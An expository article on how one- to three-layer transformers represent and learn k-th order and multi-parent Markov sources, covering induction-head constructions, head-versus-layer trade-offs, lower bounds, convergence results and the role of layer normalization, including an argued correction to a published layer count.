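# How Shallow Transformers Represent and Learn k-th Order and Multi-Parent Markov Dependence: What Is Proved

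## Markov sources of order k, counting in context, and four kinds of claim

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Most current language models are transformers with many layers and billions of parameters, too large for anyone to prove much about them directly. Theorists therefore study small transformers of one to three layers on artificial data whose statistics they control. A Markov source, a standard choice for such data, produces each token at random with probabilities that depend only on a few earlier tokens. To predict such a source well, a transformer has to collect the right earlier tokens and turn them into a probability for the next one.

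Theorists now know a good deal about which small transformers can do this, but less about whether gradient descent finds the weights that do it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the prediction error. The two questions are easy to confuse because a single paper will often prove that good weights exist and then show a plot of a trained model whose weights resemble them.

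### Order, parents and offsets

In a Markov source of order k, the distribution of the next token depends only on the previous k tokens. If there are S distinct tokens, the source can be described by a table with Sᵏ rows, one for each sequence of k tokens. Each row lists the probabilities of the S possible next tokens. This table is called the transition kernel. It has S rows for a first-order source, but it grows quickly with k, and a source of order 8 over two tokens has 256 rows.

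A token's parents, the earlier tokens on which it directly depends, need not be adjacent. A parent's offset is the number of positions back at which it lies. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source by a fixed list of offsets, the parent set, which may skip positions. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) gives the example of a token that depends on the tokens two and four places back. An ordinary source of order k has offsets 1, 2, and so on up to k. The source with offsets 2 and 4 is also a fourth-order source whose kernel does not depend on two of its four inputs. With two symbols, the fourth-order table has 16 rows but only four different ones, so a predictor that matches all four tokens divides its evidence among 16 contexts when four would be enough.

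Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, generalize further by letting each position have its own parents, anywhere earlier in the sequence. Their framework covers a prompt of question-and-answer pairs, where each answer's parent is the question before it and the questions have no parents. Fixed offsets are the special case in which every position's parents are the same distances back.

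Papers in this field use "n-gram" inconsistently, so their numbers can differ by one for the same order. Order here counts the preceding tokens, as above. A "bigram" model predicts from one preceding token, so it has order 1, and Varre and colleagues' "k-gram estimator" likewise matches k − 1 tokens. Chen and colleagues instead use "n-gram" for a source with n parents.

### A kernel in the context or in the weights

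Researchers use these sources for two different tasks. In one, they draw a new transition kernel for every sequence. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) trains transformers on this task, so one training sequence may come from a source that nearly always follows a 1 with a 0, and the next from a source that almost never does. Because the kernel keeps changing, fixed weights cannot store it, and the transformer has to estimate it from the tokens in each sequence. This is a form of in-context learning, which means adapting to the input without changing the weights.

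In the other task the kernel stays the same for all sequences. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, sort the past positions into groups. Their source averages the token vectors within each group, multiplies each average by that group's fixed matrix, adds the results and converts the sum into probabilities. Training can store those matrices in the weights, so a single attention layer with one head per group solves the task. Because the source only adds the groups' contributions before converting them to probabilities, it cannot express a rule like "a 1 is likely exactly when the two parents differ", which a general kernel table can represent.

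In both tasks, the offsets are the same in every sequence, even when the kernel changes. The transformer is not given the offsets and has to learn them during training.

### Counting what followed

With a redrawn kernel, the natural thing to do is count. Take the last k tokens, find every earlier place where the same k tokens occurred, and look at what came next. The estimated probability of a token s is

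(matches followed by s) / (all matches).

*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) calls this the conditional k-gram. It is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the relevant row of the kernel, meaning the row that makes the observed continuations most probable.

The sequence 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 ends in 0 1. That pair occurred twice before, at positions 1 and 2, where a 1 followed, and at positions 4 and 5, where a 0 followed. The conditional 2-gram therefore gives probability 1/2 to each symbol. The conditional 1-gram matches only the last token. The earlier 1s are at positions 2, 3 and 5, and the tokens after them are 1, 0 and 0, so the conditional 1-gram gives probability 2/3 to the symbol 0.

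The same counting works for parents that are not adjacent. Suppose the only parent lies two places back, so the parent of the token being predicted is the 0 at position 7. Three earlier tokens also had a 0 two places before them, and they are 1, 0 and 1. The estimate for 0 is now 1/3, so the favoured symbol changes from 0 to 1. A predictor that uses the wrong offsets can therefore favour the wrong symbol even if it counts correctly.

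At order 3 the method fails on this sequence because the last three tokens, 0 0 1, have not occurred before, and the formula divides zero by zero. Even when the context has occurred before, plain counting gives probability zero to any continuation that has not yet followed it, which is too confident after two or three observations. Counts this low are realistic. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case with order 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, so there are 25 possible contexts, and each appears about two and a half times on average in a sequence of 64 tokens.

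The repair is old and simple. Suppose each row of the kernel is an independent draw from a Dirichlet distribution, the standard probability distribution over lists of probabilities. Let N(u) be the number of times the context u has occurred so far with a token after it, and N(u, s) the number of those times that the token was s. D'Angelo and colleagues show that for every order k the Bayes-optimal prediction, the best possible one given the prior and the sequence so far, is

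(N(u, s) + α) / (N(u) + αS),

where α is the parameter of the Dirichlet distribution (taken here to be the same for every token). With α = 1, which makes all possible rows equally likely in advance, the formula amounts to adding one imaginary sighting of each token to the real counts. This is Laplace smoothing. In the example, the first-order estimate for 0 drops from 2/3 to 3/5, the second-order estimate stays at 1/2, and the third-order estimate, undefined before, becomes 1/2.

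So the conditional k-gram is not Bayes-optimal on a finite sequence, but it approaches the optimum as the counts grow and outweigh the imaginary sightings. The formula also depends on the rows being independent. D'Angelo and colleagues consider a second prior under which contexts that end in the same token tend to have similar rows. Counts from shorter contexts then provide information about longer ones, and the optimal prediction no longer has a simple closed form.

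### The parts of a transformer

Each token enters the transformer as a vector called its embedding. In most of the proofs, this is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's slot and 0 everywhere else.

An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. To update position n, the head takes the inner product of n's query with the key of every position up to n; this number is the score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

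weight of position i = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ).

The weights are positive and sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. A head "attends" to the positions with large weights. When one position's score is much higher than all the others, the softmax gives that position nearly all the weight, and the head in effect copies its value.

A layer can run several heads in parallel. It adds their output to the vector already at that position, a step called a residual connection. Many of the proofs instead use a "disentangled" transformer, which appends each head's output to the vector so that nothing is overwritten. Nichani and colleagues prove that disentangled transformers can represent exactly what ordinary attention-only transformers can. However, their vectors get longer with every layer, which matters when comparing model sizes.

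When attention scores are computed from token embeddings alone, a token gets the same score whether it is one place back or five. Relative positional encoding adds learned parameters that depend only on the distance between the two positions. In the simplest version, each distance has one number, which is added to the score. If the number for distance 3 is very large, the head copies the token three places back, whatever that token is. A source with fixed offsets requires this kind of copying by distance.

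The feedforward layer works on each position separately. It applies a linear map, sets negative entries to zero, and applies a second linear map. It can combine the information the attention heads gather in ways that a weighted average cannot.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. These proofs use it only to give a vector unit length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) describes how to do this by concatenating the vector with its negative. The mean is then zero and the standard deviation is proportional to the vector's length, so the division leaves only the vector's direction, up to a known constant. An attention-only transformer has neither layer normalization nor a nonlinear feedforward layer.

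### The first-order induction head

With these parts, two attention layers can compute the conditional 1-gram. The circuit that does this is called an induction head, and interpretability researchers had found it in language models before anyone trained transformers on random Markov chains.

In the first step, copying, a first-layer head uses relative positional encoding alone to attend to the previous position, and writes the token there into the current position's vector. Every position then holds its own token and the one before it. In the second step, matching, a second-layer head at the end of the sequence uses the last token as its query and the copied tokens as its keys, so the score is high wherever the copied token equals the last token. The values are the positions' own tokens, so the head averages over the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last token.

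On the example sequence, whose last token is 1, it works out like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copied previous token | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy equals the last token? | – | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The matching positions, 3, 4 and 6, hold the tokens 1, 0 and 0. Their average gives 2/3 to the symbol 0, as before.

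The answer is exactly 2/3 only if the non-matching positions receive no weight, but a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Suppose matches score β, non-matches score 0, and the head ignores position 1, which has no predecessor. With w = exp(β), the probability of 0 is (2w + 1)/(3w + 4). At β = 0 this is 3/7, the plain frequency of 0 among the last seven tokens. At β = 5 it is about 0.663, and it approaches 2/3 as β tends to infinity. This is why so many of the theorems contain parameters that "tend to infinity". D'Angelo and colleagues treat the imperfection as useful, because at a finite β the head blends the count for the full context with counts for shorter ones, which is a kind of smoothing.

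Rajaraman and colleagues extend the definition to higher orders. A k-th order induction head is an attention head that attends most to exactly those positions whose preceding k tokens match the last k tokens of the sequence. Given such a head, a transformer only has to sharpen the softmax to get the conditional k-gram. The matching step hardly changes as k grows, but copying becomes harder because each position must carry k earlier tokens in a form that allows comparison. The most direct way to do that takes k heads.

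### Four kinds of claim

The statement that transformers "can learn" Markov sources may rest on any of four kinds of evidence, and they are not interchangeable.

A representation result proves that suitable weights exist by writing them down and checking the output, much as in the table above. Rajaraman and colleagues prove in this way that an attention-only transformer with two layers, one head per layer and vectors of 3S + 2 entries can represent the conditional 1-gram. The proof does not involve training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) state in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* that the existence of a capable transformer does not guarantee that standard training produces one. The numerical precision a construction needs also matters. The infinite parameters in the attention-only constructions of Rajaraman and colleagues are harmless,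 because a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length T keeps the error to about 1/T.

Lower bounds prove that no choice of weights works below a certain size, but they differ in which transformers they cover and what they rule out. One of Rajaraman and colleagues' bounds applies to every one-layer transformer computing at a given precision, including those with feedforward layers and layer normalization. Their bounds for deeper networks are conditional. They cover attention-only transformers in which all layers before the last attend by position alone, and they show that a network below the bound cannot implement a k-th order induction head, not that it cannot compute the conditional k-gram. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds would not apply to a transformer that computed the right counts by another mechanism.

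Another kind of claim is observed training, in which someone trains a transformer and reports what happened. Such reports are often the best available evidence about realistic architectures, but negative ones need particular caution. Rajaraman and colleagues quote Edelman and colleagues as finding that single-head models could not beat a bigram predictor on higher-order sources. Rajaraman and colleagues then trained two-layer, single-head transformers for longer, with layer normalization and feedforward layers, and these learned sources of order 4. Models with a third layer learned sources of order 8, the highest order tried. The earlier failure and the later success are both results about particular models and training runs, and the success proves nothing about orders above 8.

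A convergence result is a proof that a stated training procedure, from a stated starting point, reaches a stated solution. It is the hardest of the four kinds of claim to prove, and the available theorems rely on simplifications. Nichani and colleagues prove convergence for sources in which each token has at most one parent; for several parents, they give a construction and experiments. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves a representation theorem for every order k but a convergence theorem only for order 1, and states that the representation theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the weights. Proofs about the shape of the loss are related but do not establish convergence. Varre and colleagues prove that the gradient almost vanishes at weights that count with too short a context. That would explain why training stalls there, but it does not show that training reaches such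 weights or ever leaves them.

What a convergence theorem establishes depends partly on which parameters are trained. In the convergence theorem of *What One Cannot, Two Can*, these are the positional parameters of the first layer and a single scale factor in the second. The remaining weights are fixed in advance at values that are right or nearly right, so the theorem is about completing an induction head that is already partly built.

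Initialization matters just as much, especially with several heads. Heads that start identical receive identical gradients and stay identical, so they cannot each learn a different parent. Chen and colleagues avoid this by initializing each head to favour a different offset. Their theorem covers several parents, but the heads are already partly specialized before training begins.

The loss is the quantity that training reduces. Language models use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next. Chen and colleagues also use it, but add a tiny constant inside the logarithm so that a probability of zero does not make the loss infinite. They average it over the whole data distribution (the population loss), whereas a real training run uses a finite sample. They also replace gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps.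 Cheng and colleagues depart much further from practice. Their theorem concerns a specially designed measure of information that assigns each head its own parent-to-child relationship, and the theorem does not carry over to ordinary next-token training.

Nichani and colleagues train the first attention layer while the second is frozen, then train the second while the first is frozen. Chen and colleagues train in three stages: the feedforward layer, then the positional parameters of the first attention layer, then the scale factor of the second. They use stages mainly to make the analysis manageable, and their theorem covers only staged training. They report that training everything at once, as people do in practice, gave similar results in their experiments.

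## One head per parent, or more layers instead

A proof that training finds good weights for order k must first establish that such weights exist. The simplest ones extend the first-order induction head by using k copying heads in the first layer instead of one. Head j gives every position a copy of the token j places back. A single head in the second layer scores each position by how many of its copies match the corresponding tokens at the end of the sequence.

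### The design with k heads

Rajaraman and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.4 that an attention-only transformer built this way can represent the conditional k-gram. It has two layers, k heads in the first layer, and vectors of (k + 2)S + k + 1 entries. At each position, S entries hold the position's own token in one-hot form, kS hold the copies, S hold the output of the second layer, k hold the positional encoding, with one for each distance, and one holds a constant. With two symbols, the vectors have 14 entries for order 3 and 29 for order 8.

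In the first layer, the constant entry supplies the same query at every position. The positional encoding gives head j a large score at distance j and zero at all other distances.

Each position then holds k + 1 tokens in separate slots: its own and the k before it. That is one more than the order because positions play two different roles in the second layer. The last position, T, has to present the final k tokens of the sequence, which are its own token and the first k − 1 copies. An earlier position i has to present the k tokens that came before it, which are its k copies without its own token. The query and key matrices therefore read the same list of slots, shifted by one, and the score is

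score of position i = β × (number of j from 1 to k for which the token at i − j equals the token at T + 1 − j).

Take the sequence 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 again, this time with order 2. The last two tokens are 0 1.

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The two tokens before it | 0 1 | 1 1 | 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 0 | 0 0 |
| Matches with 0 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

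Positions 3 and 6 have the top score. They hold a 1 and a 0, so a sharp softmax gives each symbol probability 1/2, the same as the conditional 2-gram.

The design also produces a prediction when the conditional k-gram is undefined, as it is for this sequence at order 3. Among positions with three predecessors, 4 and 6 have the contexts closest to the final 0 0 1, with two matching tokens each, and both positions hold a 0. A very sharp head restricted to positions with three predecessors would therefore predict 0 with near certainty from two imperfect matches. This differs from falling back on a shorter context, because a mismatch in the middle lowers the score as much as one at the far end. For example, position 4 follows 0 1 1, which differs from 0 0 1 only in the second token.

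Positions near the start cause problems in all of these designs. A head that should copy from three places back has nothing to copy at position 2, so it spreads its attention evenly and stores an average, which can score nearly as high as a real match. Rajaraman and colleagues' formula counts only positions after the k-th, and in a long sequence the few early ones have little effect.

### Parents at arbitrary positions

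Nichani and colleagues use the same idea for their general graphs, in which each position has either its own k parents anywhere earlier in the sequence or none. In their Construction 2, head ℓ of the first layer copies the ℓ-th parent. A head cannot always find its parent by looking back a fixed distance. In one of their test graphs, position i depends on the token just before it and on another about halfway back to the start, so the distance to the second parent grows along the sequence. Each position therefore carries a one-hot label of its own index, and each head has a table with an entry for every pair of positions.

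The last position again needs special treatment, because token T + 1 does not exist yet and position T has to collect that token's parents. In Construction 2, each head therefore copies a parent of T + 1 to position T, instead of a parent of T. The second layer can then compare the slots one for one, without a shift, and the score of position i is β times the number of its parents that equal the corresponding parents of T + 1.

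This exception has a small side effect. Position T always matches itself perfectly, so the head counts the last token as if it were one more observed continuation. The estimate becomes

(matches followed by s, plus 1 if the last token is s) / (all matches + 1).

In the order-2 example, the extra count moves the probability of a 1 from 1/2 to 2/3. With N true matches, the extra count can move the estimate by at most 1/(N + 1), so the error shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows.

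Positions without parents mostly drop out by themselves. With no parent to copy, a head averages all the tokens so far, so it contributes the frequency of the wanted token among them to the score. This frequency is below 1 unless every token so far has been the same. That can happen at the very start, and Nichani and colleagues note that a vanishing fraction of such positions may be included.

Their design handles far more patterns than relative positional encoding can, but it needs much longer vectors. After the first layer, each vector has (k + 1)(S + T) entries, most of them for position labels. With two symbols, order 3 and 64 tokens, that is 264 entries, compared with 14 in Rajaraman and colleagues' design.

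If a transformer has only relative positional encoding, a parent set with gaps can take more than one head per parent. Suppose the offsets are 2 and 4. The earlier positions need copies from 2 and 4 places back. The last position is one step before the token to be predicted, so it needs copies from 1 and 3 places back. Each head copies from the same distance at every position, so this design takes four heads for two parents. The problem is slight with offsets 1 to k, because the two sets of distances overlap almost completely. One remedy is to put a blank token where the next token will go and predict from there. The same distances then work at every position, and two heads are enough.

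### How sharp the second layer must be

A full match scores βk and a near miss scores β(k − 1). The softmax exponentiates these scores, so a full match gets e^β times the weight of a near miss for any order k. This is an advantage of giving each token its own slot, and designs that pack the history into a single vector lose it.

How large β has to be depends on how many non-matching positions compete. Suppose there are N full matches and at most T other positions. Each of the others has at most e^(−β) times the weight of a match, so together they take a share of at most Te^(−β)/N. To keep that share below ε, it is enough that

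β ≥ log(T / (εN)).

In the worst case, there is a single match, and keeping the error below 1/T takes β = 2 log T, or about 14 for a sequence of 1,000 tokens. So the "infinite" parameters in these proofs can be quite modest. In Nichani and colleagues' training theorem for one parent, the second layer's scale also grows with the logarithm of an effective sequence length, which is roughly the number of independent samples in the sequence.

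Usually there is more than one match, and most competitors miss by more than one token. If all Sᵏ contexts are about equally common, the number of positions with m mismatches is proportional to (k choose m)(S − 1)^m, and each has weight e^(−βm) relative to a full match. Adding these up with the binomial theorem gives the share of attention on full matches:

1 / (1 + (S − 1)e^(−β))ᵏ.

Limiting the other positions to a share ε of the attention therefore requires β of about log(k(S − 1)/ε). With two symbols and ε at 1 per cent, β is about 4.6 at order 1 and 6.7 at order 8, so higher orders need only a slightly sharper softmax.

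### Replacing heads with layers

The number of heads adds more to the model's size. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that the two-layer design needs roughly k times as many parameters. A deeper transformer needs only one head per layer, because later layers can copy what earlier layers have already collected.

*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) gives a slower version of this. It proves that a transformer with n − 1 layers and a single head can represent any n-gram model, which here means k layers for order k. The setting is somewhat different, since the kernel is fixed and stored in the weights, so there is no counting, and the attention is "hard", meaning that the highest-scoring position gets all the weight. In every layer, each position attends to its immediate neighbour and adds just one token to its list, because the neighbour holds only one token that the position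 lacks.

Copying from further back in each successive layer avoids this overlap. In Rajaraman and colleagues' Theorem 4.5, the first layer copies from one place back, the second from two, the third from four, and so on. Each copied list starts where the position's own list ends, so the list doubles in length with every layer.

For order 3, this is what happens at position 8 of the example sequence:

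| Stage | What position 8 holds | Where the new part comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | its own token |
| After layer 1 | 0 1 | position 7, which held 0 |
| After layer 2 | 1 0 0 1 | position 6, which held 1 0 |
| Layer 3 | (compares histories) | all positions |

After two layers, every position holds four tokens, its own and the three before it. Layer 3 then works like the second layer of the k-head design. It compares the last three tokens held at position 8, which are 0 0 1, with the first three held at position 6. Position 6 holds 1 0 1 0, so its first three are 1 0 1, and two of the three tokens match.

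In the proof, each gathering head splits its attention evenly between its own position and the earlier one, and writes the sum of their two lists next to the list already there. Because the position still has its own list, a later linear map can subtract it from the sum and recover the earlier position's list exactly. Every token keeps its own slot, a full match still scores one unit more than a near miss, and the sharpness calculation above applies unchanged.

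Doubling uses far fewer heads at high orders. At order 127, the k-head design has 127 heads in the first layer and one in the second, while doubling has eight heads in all, spread over seven gathering layers and one matching layer. The vectors are no shorter, though, because each position still has to store the whole history. The stated bound on their size is 2k(S + 1) + S, which can be almost twice the size in the k-head design.

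Doubling suits parents that are close together. With parents at offsets 1 and 64, it would collect 65 tokens to use two. Other jumps can collect fewer. If one layer copies from one place back and the next copies from 63 places back, each position holds the tokens 0, 1, 63 and 64 places back, which include both parents. Nichani and colleagues' general graphs may have no such regular pattern. There, copying the tokens gathered at a parent's position brings in that parent's own parents, which are usually not needed. Single-head layers can still collect one parent each, but gathering all k parents then takes k layers.

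### The published layer count is one too low

Rajaraman and colleagues state in Theorem 4.5 that the doubling design needs log₂(k + 1) layers, rounded up. For order 3 this formula gives two layers, but the trace above has three. For order 1 it gives one layer, but the ordinary induction head has two, one for copying and one for matching.

At order 7, the formula in Theorem 4.5 contradicts Theorem 6.3 of the same paper. Theorem 6.3 concerns attention-only transformers with one head per layer, in which every layer before the last attends by position alone. If such a transformer has L ≤ 1 + log₂(k − 2) layers, its last layer cannot be a k-th order induction head. At k = 7 the bound is about 3.3, so three layers are too few, but Theorem 4.5 gives exactly three. The doubling design satisfies all the extra conditions in Theorem 6.3, so they do not resolve the conflict.

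The mistake is in the last step of the appendix proof. The proof rounds k + 1 up to a power of two, k*, and writes ℓ* for log₂ k*. It correctly shows that each position has collected 2^ℓ tokens after ℓ layers, but then it puts the matching in layer ℓ*. Only ℓ* − 1 layers come before that one, so its input covers k*/2 tokens, but the proof uses k* tokens from it. At order 7, two gathering layers collect four tokens, and the matching needs eight. The proof's positional encodings include jumps of 1, 2 and 4, which take three gathering layers, so the matching has to happen in the fourth layer.

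The correct count for this construction is therefore 1 + ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉. The conference version of Rajaraman and colleagues' paper (NeurIPS 2024) still gives the lower figure in the theorem, the summary of results and the appendix. The preprint record lists only one version, from July 2024, and no correction.

| Order k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers stated in Theorem 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
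| Gathering layers plus one for matching | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Fewest layers that Theorem 6.3 allows | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The stated count falls below the permitted minimum at orders 6, 7, 10 and most orders above 10. The corrected count never falls below the minimum, and from order 3 on it equals the minimum except when the order k is a power of two or one more than a power of two, where it is one layer higher.

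The main result, that depth grows with the logarithm of k, still holds. The stated vector size also holds, since the proof already sets aside room for k* tokens. But anyone who uses the formula to choose the number of layers in an attention-only model should add one.

### What heads and layers can buy together

The k-head design and the doubling design are extremes of one scheme. A gathering layer with H heads can copy the lists from H other positions into each position, which makes each list H + 1 times as long. Suppose two heads copy from 1 and 2 places back, and two heads in the next layer copy from 3 and 6 places back. Each position then holds nine tokens, which is enough for order 8 with three layers in total. The scheme works whenever the product of (H + 1) over all the gathering layers is at least k + 1.

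Rajaraman and colleagues' Theorem 6.5 shows that this is close to the best possible for such models. The last layer can be a k-th order induction head only if the product of (H + 1) over all earlier layers is at least k − 1, and a product of k + 1 is enough.

Two special cases follow from the theorem. With one head per layer, every factor is 2 and the product is 2^(L − 1), so the condition 2^(L − 1) ≤ k − 2 becomes L ≤ 1 + log₂(k − 2), which is Theorem 6.3. With two layers, the only factor is H + 1, so the design fails whenever H ≤ k − 3, which is Theorem 6.4. A two-layer model of this kind therefore needs at least k − 2 heads in its first layer, and the explicit design uses k.

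The proof counts how many numbers about the past can reach the last layer. With two symbols written as +1 and −1, everything computed before the last layer is linear in the tokens if the early attention weights depend only on position and there is no layer normalization or nonlinear feedforward layer. After the embedding, each position holds one number, its own token. Each first-layer head adds a weighted sum of earlier tokens, so H heads bring the total to H + 1. The next layer keeps these numbers, and each of its H heads adds a weighted sum of each one over other positions, which brings the total to (H + 1)². The proof expresses this total as the rank of a matrix.

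Having few numbers does not by itself mean losing information. Suppose that k = 2, that the last two tokens are a and b, and that the last layer receives only the number 2a − b. The four possible pairs give

(+1, −1) → 3, (+1, +1) → 1, (−1, −1) → −1, (−1, +1) → −3.

All four values are different, so this one number identifies the pair. But the attention score is an inner product, so it is linear in the number. As the last two tokens vary, a linear function is largest at 3 or −3, unless it is constant. The score for an earlier position that follows (+1, +1) would have to peak at 1, and no choice of weights can make it do so.

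The general argument has the same form. Fix an earlier position and its history, and let the last k tokens vary. The score is linear in those tokens and depends on them through at most R combinations, where R is the product from the theorem. A term that does not involve the position's history can add one more combination. If R + 1 is less than k, the k tokens can change in some direction without changing the score. Rajaraman and colleagues show that there is then always a history for which either two different endings of the sequence tie, or the score for the matching ending is a weighted average of the scores for other endings. In both cases the matching ending cannot have the single highest score. The argument does not require the k tokens to be adjacent, so it should hold equally for k parents at scattered offsets.

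### How far the lower bound reaches

The bound assumes that early layers attend by position alone, and the attention maps of trained attention-only models come fairly close to that.

A more serious limitation is that ruling out an induction head does not necessarily rule out computing the conditional k-gram. Rajaraman and colleagues define the induction head by fixing a position and asking which sequences give it the most attention, but a model that computes the conditional k-gram only has to rank the positions correctly within each sequence. They leave open whether the same size limit holds for the conditional k-gram.

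The restriction to attention-only models matters most in practice. Theorem 6.5 rules out a fourth-order induction head with two layers and one head per layer, and a sixth-order one with three layers. The trained models that learned orders 4 and 8 at those sizes do not contradict the theorem, because they also had layer normalization and feedforward layers. Rajaraman and colleagues take these models' success as a sign that the nonlinear parts provide the extra capability. That is plausible, though the low test losses alone do not show which part is responsible. Explicit constructions with layer normalization give firmer evidence. They handle every order with three layers of one head each or, as *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves, with two layers and at most two heads per layer.

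## Packing the history into one vector, and why layer normalization matters

The k-head design gives every past token its own slot, so its vectors grow with the order k. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this by adding all k tokens into a single vector. Their Theorem 5.1, which covers representation but not learning, states that a transformer with three layers, one head per layer, relative positional encoding and layer normalization can represent the conditional k-gram for every k. The length of its vectors is proportional to S, the number of distinct tokens, and does not depend on k.

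### A sum that keeps the order

A head that averages the last k tokens with equal weights loses their order, since 0 1 and 1 0 both come out as half a 0 and half a 1. Unequal weights can preserve it, for example 1 for the newest token, 3 for the one before it, 9 for the next, and so on up to 3^(k−1) for the oldest. Adding up the weighted one-hot embeddings gives a history vector with S entries. With two symbols and k = 2, the history 0 1 becomes (3, 1), because the older token, 0, adds 3 to the first entry. The history 1 0 becomes (1, 3), 0 0 becomes (4, 0) and 1 1 becomes (0, 4).

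Different histories always have different vectors. In base 3, each entry contains only the digits 0 and 1, and the 1s mark the positions in the history where that entry's token occurred. For example, the history 0 1 1 becomes (9, 4), which is (100, 011) in base 3.

A softmax can produce these weights because it exponentiates its scores. *What One Cannot, Two Can* gives the token i places back a positional score of C + i log 3, for i from 0 to k − 1, and gives everything further back a score of 0. Exponentiating turns these scores into 3^i × e^C inside the window and 1 outside it. As C grows, the share of the weight outside the window shrinks toward zero, while the ratios inside it stay the same. The weights must also sum to one, so at order 2 the head outputs (3/4, 1/4) instead of (3, 1). This doesn't matter because a later step rescales the vector anyway. Rajaraman and colleagues print a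 formula that multiplies the positional scores by the large constant, which would give the oldest token in the window all the weight as the constant grows. Adding the constant instead repairs the proof.

The idea predates the transformer. *A Fixed-Size Encoding Method for Variable-Length Sequences* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) encodes a whole word sequence with weights that shrink by a constant factor α for each step into the past. It proves that the code is unique if α is at most 1/2, and that for any bounded length only finitely many values between 1/2 and 1 fail. One value that fails is about 0.618, where α + α² = 1. The two previous tokens together then weigh as much as the newest one, so 0 0 1 and 1 1 0 have the same vector. Trained networks can use such a code. On a corpus of about a million words, a feedforward model given this code reached a perplexity of 116 (lower is better),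 compared with 176 for one given only the last word.

### Gather, shift and compare

In the first layer, each position n collects the history vector of the k tokens ending at n. In the second layer, it collects a shifted history vector, which covers the k tokens before n. The last layer needs both vectors for the same reason as in the k-head design. The third-layer head compares the first-layer vector at position T with the shifted vector at every position, attends to the positions where the two agree, and averages the tokens there.

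Rajaraman and colleagues build the shifted vector from scratch, using a second head that covers distances 1 to k instead of 0 to k − 1. They could instead copy the finished vector from the previous position, as an ordinary induction head copies a single token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* later removed the need for this extra layer.

The theorem covers k consecutive tokens, but the design adapts easily to parents with gaps. For parents at offsets 2 and 4, the first-layer head puts its weights on the tokens one and three places back, and the shift turns these distances into two and four. One head in each layer is enough, whereas separate copying took four heads in the first layer.

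### Why the raw dot product picks the wrong history

The third layer needs a score that is highest when two history vectors are equal. A plain dot product does not have this property, because longer vectors tend to score higher. For example, at order 2, the sequence 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 ends in 0 1, so the vector to match is (3, 1).

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
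| The two tokens before it | 0 1 | 1 1 | 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 0 | 0 0 |
| History vector | (3, 1) | (0, 4) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Dot product with (3, 1) | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Same, at unit length | 1 | 0.316 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.949 |

Positions 3 and 6 are the true matches, and each scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. Position 8, which follows 0 0, scores 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12. A sharp softmax would put nearly all its weight on position 8 and predict a 1 almost with certainty, although the conditional 2-gram gives 1/2. Once all vectors have unit length, the true matches score 1 and position 8 scores 0.949.

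No choice of query or key matrices fixes the raw version. The vector (3, 1) is three quarters of (4, 0) plus one quarter of (0, 4), so any linear score of (3, 1) is the same weighted average of their scores and cannot exceed both. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) proves more generally that no query gives its highest score to a key in the interior of the convex hull of the other keys (the set of all their weighted averages). The paper also reports finding such keys in a transformer trained on language.

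Nearly all history vectors have this problem. Every history that mixes tokens is a weighted average of histories that repeat one token k times. If all of these repeated-token histories occur in the sequence, only S of the Sᵏ possible histories can ever have the single highest score. With two symbols at order 8, that is 2 out of 256.

Scaling to unit length removes the obstacle, because no point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it. For unit vectors a and b, expanding the squared distance gives ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2⟨a, b⟩, and therefore

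⟨a, b⟩ = 1 − ½‖a − b‖².

The dot product now measures how close the two vectors are, and it reaches its maximum of 1 only when they are equal. Scaling also keeps different histories distinct. The entries of every history vector of a given order have the same sum (4 in the example), so two of these vectors can point in the same direction only if they are equal.

Normalization is the only nonlinear step in this proof apart from the softmax. The feedforward layers just select entries, which are never negative, so setting negative entries to zero changes nothing. The lower bounds for attention-only transformers require everything before the last layer to be linear in the tokens, so they do not apply here.

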